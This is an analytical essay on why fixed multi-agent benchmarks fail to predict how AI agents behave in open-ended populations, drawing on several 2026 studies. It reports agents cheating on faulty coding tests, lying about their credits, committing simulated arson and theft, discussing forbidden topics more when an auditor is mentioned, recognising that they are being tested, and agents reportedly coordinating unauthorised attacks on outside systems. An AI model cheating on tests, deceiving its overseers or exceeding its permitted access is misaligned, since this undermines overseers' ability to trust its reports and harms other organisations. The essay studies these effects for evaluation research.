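A researcher who knew all four payoffs could have predicted this, so a changing mix of agents doesn't by itself make benchmarks useless. But the prediction works only because there are two policies to copy and the payoffs never change. An open-ended population can have more policies, and its payoffs can change.

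### What the benchmarks keep fixed

The three benchmarks list every possible action before play begins, so agents can't add new actions or communication channels. Agents that can write and run programs may create both, including some that a payoff table drawn up beforehand would leave out. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe an incident at OpenAI in which agents set up a message board on the company's internal infrastructure and used it to share security flaws and coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems.

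The benchmarks also reset after every episode. A marine killed in one SMAC battle doesn't affect the next, and debts, grudges and reputations can't carry over either. Suppose an agent gains 3 points by cheating a partner, who then refuses to deal with it, so that the agent loses 1 point in each later encounter. A test that resets after the first encounter records only the gain of 3, but after five more encounters the agent is 2 points worse off than if it had been honest.

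The designer fixes the set of agents $I$ in advance, which limits entry and exit. Units can die in SMAC and MAgent, but no new ones arrive. The predator-prey study did have births, but only under its designers' rules. Crawley and Tanaka use a mathematical model to show why group size can matter when agents recruit others. If working together makes agents better at recruiting, a small group may shrink while a larger group of equally able agents grows. They call this a toy theory, but it gives a reason to doubt that results from a few agents will hold for many.

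Finally, one designer writes all the rewards in a benchmark, whereas agents in a marketplace have different owners, who want different things and may keep their instructions secret. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A benchmark resembles the first kind because one research team controls every agent. Melting Pot and Neural MMO bring in unfamiliar bots or rival teams' agents, but their designers still fix the available actions and the episode length.

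### Five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) loosened several of these rules at once. They placed ten agents, each run by a language model, in a simulated town for 15 days. The town had more than 40 locations and received real weather reports and news. Agents had over 120 tools for talking, paying each other, publishing and voting. They also kept memories and diaries, and recorded how much they trusted one another.

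Each agent started with three credits. It needed credits to recharge its energy, and it died if its energy ran out. A proposal with 70% support could change the town's constitution, add a new tool, or create or remove an agent. Agents could also punch each other, steal credits and set buildings on fire, although their instructions called these actions crimes.

Akkil and colleagues compared five towns with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four of them, a single model ran all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini). The fifth town had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. They ran each set-up "several times", without giving the number, and reported one representative run of each.

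| Town | Alive at the end | Violations | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate, with some dissent |
| Grok | 0 | Rose quickly until the population died out | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | The most active, with much more dissent |

In the mixed town, two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. The next table gives violations as a percentage of all actions, so that each model's own town can be compared with the mixed one.

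| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues call the differences *normative drift*. In their view, an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it.

The change for Claude comes from three violations by one agent, Kade. On the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town, where it committed no violations. If its violation rate per action had been the same in both towns, it would still have had about a 26% chance of committing none in the Claude town, so the numbers alone are weak evidence of a change.

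The timing and the target make it likely that Flora provoked Kade, but that doesn't mean Kade's norms drifted. A fixed policy produces different actions when an agent observes different things. Kade may have been disposed to retaliate all along and not shown it in the Claude town because nobody there committed arson. The argument about benchmarks holds either way, because Kade's clean record among other Claude agents did not predict what it would do as Flora's neighbour.

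The drop for Grok is much larger. At the Grok town's rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 violations, but they committed 10. However, they had only three of the ten roles. In the Grok town, Grok agents also played the resource strategist and the conflict mediator, who was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict". Both agents were involved in attacks or threats within 90 minutes of the first punch. A fairer test would have compared agents with the same three roles in both towns.

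The instructions also encouraged some of the violence. Every agent had a need for influence, and its prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, with a reminder that violence was criminal. The exact counts are also uncertain, since the paper reports 28 arsons by Flora in one place and 56 in another.

Akkil and colleagues present their findings as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models, which were versions chosen for their lower cost. The study gives good reason to suspect that surroundings affect behaviour, but with one reported run per town, it can't show how large the effect is.

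Results also depend heavily on what researchers count. The Claude town had no violent crime, theft or arson, but it had more confirmed deception than any other town. In 18 cases, agents there told others they had run out of credits when the town's records showed they still had some.

### Changing only the peers

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of peers from the effects of roles and models. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, ran 420 teams, each with three agents of the same model and a scripted fourth member. Every agent had its own coding task and five tests to pass, one of which contradicted the task's instructions. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

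The scripted teammate either said that it had cheated and that everyone did so, said that it had left the faulty test failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent. Agents cheated 66.2% of the time after the first message, 55.7% after the second and 62.9% when the teammate was silent. Each team's message was chosen at random, and each model worked on the same tasks in every condition, so the messages are the best explanation for the difference.

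The average effect was small because some models had firm habits of cheating or not cheating, and peers influenced only the other models. Agents also picked up the excuse that cheating was normal. Of those that cheated, 13.7% used it after the dishonest message, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Ozer and colleagues told half of the teams that a human auditor would read their chat. All agents had instructions not to discuss their tasks, but the teams told about the auditor did so twice as much.

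Wrong answers can spread in a similar way. In a test reported in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), an agent endorsed false statements 14.2% of the time when it answered alone, 9.0% after it read correct answers from peers, and 32.6% after it read wrong ones. Its tendency to endorse falsehoods therefore depended partly on its peers' answers.

In both experiments, the peers' messages were fixed, so the tested agents couldn't influence them. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) allowed influence in both directions. Its agents forecast real events from January to March 2026 as news articles arrived in order of publication. In one experiment, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 worked at the same time, and each could see the group's combined forecast for every question. Their forecasts converged, while the forecasts of copies working separately diverged.

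The scoring rewarded forecasts that added something to the group's view, so the agents converged despite having a reason not to. They performed about as well as they did alone. Suppose, for example, that three agents put the chance of an event at 30%, 50% and 70%, and each moves halfway towards the average, giving new forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60%. They now agree more closely, but the average is still 50%, and they have learned nothing about the event. Someone who treated their agreement as that of three independent forecasters would be too confident.

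This FutureSim experiment used only three copies of one model, and the agents could not affect the events they were forecasting. Goel and colleagues kept those events fixed so that they could replay real history. In a financial market, by contrast, a popular forecast can move the price it predicts. The experiment supports the claim that agents change how others act, but it doesn't test whether success changes which agents are present.

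### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and let researchers study a population they hadn't designed. According to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), more than a million agents registered in the first week. People connected their own agents, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) notes that researchers generally don't know which models, instructions or memory systems those agents used.

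The agents interacted much less than these numbers suggest. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussions under their own posts. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with the 22% to 60% the paper gives for human platforms. That comparison is rough because the lowest human figure counts mutual followers on Twitter, not replies. However, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* also found fewer reciprocal exchanges on Moltbook than on Reddit.

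Much of the agents' behaviour came from a file of instructions, which the usual set-up made them download from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to the platform's instructions. New limits on posting had an immediate effect, but advice such as "upvote good posts" had almost none until it became a step on the checklist. The number of daily posts halved after a redesign in March.

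These changes weren't randomised, so other events could have contributed. Still, they suggest that a single file influenced the population more than its members influenced each other. Over 120,000 agents posted during the study, but counting them as independent participants would be as misleading as counting MAgent's soldiers as separate learners when they share a network.

Researchers disagree about how strongly success on Moltbook changed agents' behaviour, which is the argument's second premise. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents interacted extensively but hardly adapted to one another and that no lasting leaders emerged. However, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of content that received upvotes. Most agents had little feedback to learn from, since 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

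Agents in the controlled experiments responded clearly to what their peers wrote, but Moltbook's agents changed little. One likely reason is that Moltbook's agents, as Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them, have no persistent memory between sessions, so a post could affect an agent's next comment without affecting what it did the following day. If so, Moltbook is a poor guide to populations of agents that remember their encounters and have something to gain from them.

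People produced some of the activity attributed to agents on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that a person with the right access key could post as any registered agent. Several of the screenshots behind news stories about conscious AI came from marketing accounts run by people or showed posts that had never existed.

### Checking whether interaction caused the result

Even when every participant is an agent, the experimenter's instructions can produce what looks like social behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets six requirements for simulations that use language models to study human society:

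- Profile: the agents differ from one another.
- Interaction: they respond to what particular agents do, and not to statistics supplied by the researcher.
- Memory: they keep and update what they have learned.
- Minimal control: their instructions don't push them towards the expected result.
- Unawareness: they can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- Realism: the researchers compare the results with data about real people.

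An audit of 576 studies found that 91.1% broke at least one of these requirements and only 14 met them all. When shown the instructions from these studies, six recent models identified the purpose of the experiment in 65.2% of cases.

The researchers also repeated five experiments with better designs. In one of the originals, fake news had spread through a group of agents instructed to favour information that matched their existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents had formed the patterns of friendship and hostility that a well-known theory predicts, such as treating an enemy's enemy as a friend. These patterns appeared in 60.7% of cases when the agents read a list of who liked whom, but in 34.4% when they had to infer this from conversation. A result about how social networks grow held up under the new design.

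By these standards, Emergence World does well on interaction and memory. It does badly on minimal control because some roles called for conflict. But all five towns used the same roles, so the instructions alone can't explain why the Claude town was peaceful and the Grok town wasn't. They may explain why there was so much violence in the towns that weren't peaceful.

FutureSim's three agents interacted, but only in a very limited way. They saw only a combined forecast, which was calculated from their own current forecasts, so a change by one could affect the other two. This makes it different from the statistics that the interaction requirement rules out, though it looks similar. On Moltbook, the shared instruction file and the human posts make it hard to attribute any pattern to the agents' influence on each other.

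None of the open-ended agent societies in the audit met the realism requirement. That is a serious problem for a study that draws conclusions about people, but the requirement matters less here because a study of how AI agents behave towards each other doesn't need them to resemble people. Such a study still depends on the agents behaving as they would outside the experiment, and a model that recognises it is being tested may not.

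### What designed tests do better

Open-ended studies are hard to learn from because so much changes at once. The mixed town in Emergence World differed from the Grok town in its models, its agents' roles, and everything that happened after the first day. Ozer and colleagues changed one message, so they could tell what effect it had. Small games such as Cat and Dog have the same advantage.

Designed tests are also easy to repeat. Suppose a mixture of agents collapses in 30% of runs. A single run has a 70% chance of not collapsing, but ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one collapse. Hanabi researchers routinely play 1,000 games per pairing. Running a 15-day town simulation 1,000 times would take 41 years on one system, although many copies could run at once if researchers paid for the extra computing.

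The best designed tests look at more than the final score. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. In their notation, the metric $M$ gives two policies the same result although they differ in some property $\phi$ that matters:

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

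A *behavioural test* adds a measurement that distinguishes them, for example by examining each step they took or changing one feature of the situation.

Such differences matter especially in an open-ended population. In another of their examples, two customer service agents have equally satisfied customers, but one asks questions and solves the problem while the other immediately offers a refund. The second agent may attract people who complain only to get their money back, so its success changes who its future customers are. A test with a fixed set of customers would not reveal this, but a researcher who saw how the agent earned its rating could anticipate it.

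Cherep and colleagues want to keep competitive benchmarks and add behavioural tests to them. Akkil and colleagues likewise consider short tests of single agents necessary but not sufficient. Both positions seem right. Without designed tests, researchers would struggle to learn what an agent can do or why it fails. But good results under fixed rules do not show what the agent will do when its partners remember it, new partners arrive or someone invents a new way to communicate.

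### Evaluating whole systems

Several researchers therefore propose testing the agents, their environment and their rules together. Akkil and colleagues recommend testing a model in mixtures that represent the population it will join, over realistic lengths of time. But four models can fill ten places in 286 different mixtures, even ignoring which model gets which role. Running each mixture once for 15 days would take 4,290 days in total, and adding a fifth model would raise the number of mixtures to 1,001. Testers have to choose a few, and the population may have changed by the time they finish.

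Early warnings could reduce this cost. The towns' violation counts diverged within the first week, so Akkil and colleagues suggest that a short observation period might predict the long-term outcome. Five reported runs are too few to show how often such a prediction would be wrong. The mixed town's violations rose quickly and then levelled off, and an observer in the first week could easily have missed the levelling off.

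They also propose restricting what agents can do. Software can refuse an agent's request to burn a building, whereas an instruction not to burn buildings works only if the agent follows it. This restores one of the benchmark's fixed rules, a limited set of actions. An operator who enforces such limits makes the system less open but can place more trust in tests run under the same limits.

Crawley and Tanaka suggest increasing the population gradually in a controlled environment and measuring how its abilities change with size. Testers might then notice a threshold before releasing a large group. Their model also implies that the threshold may fall as individual agents improve, so testers would have to remeasure it for each new generation of models.

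All of these proposals need someone with access to the whole system. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has this access only when it governs every agent. Organisations that share an environment have to agree on who tests it and who can stop it. In an open environment, no organisation can assemble the full population in advance. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps for researchers and standards bodies to fill. A developer can still test its own agent with a sample of likely partners, release it in stages and watch how other agents respond.
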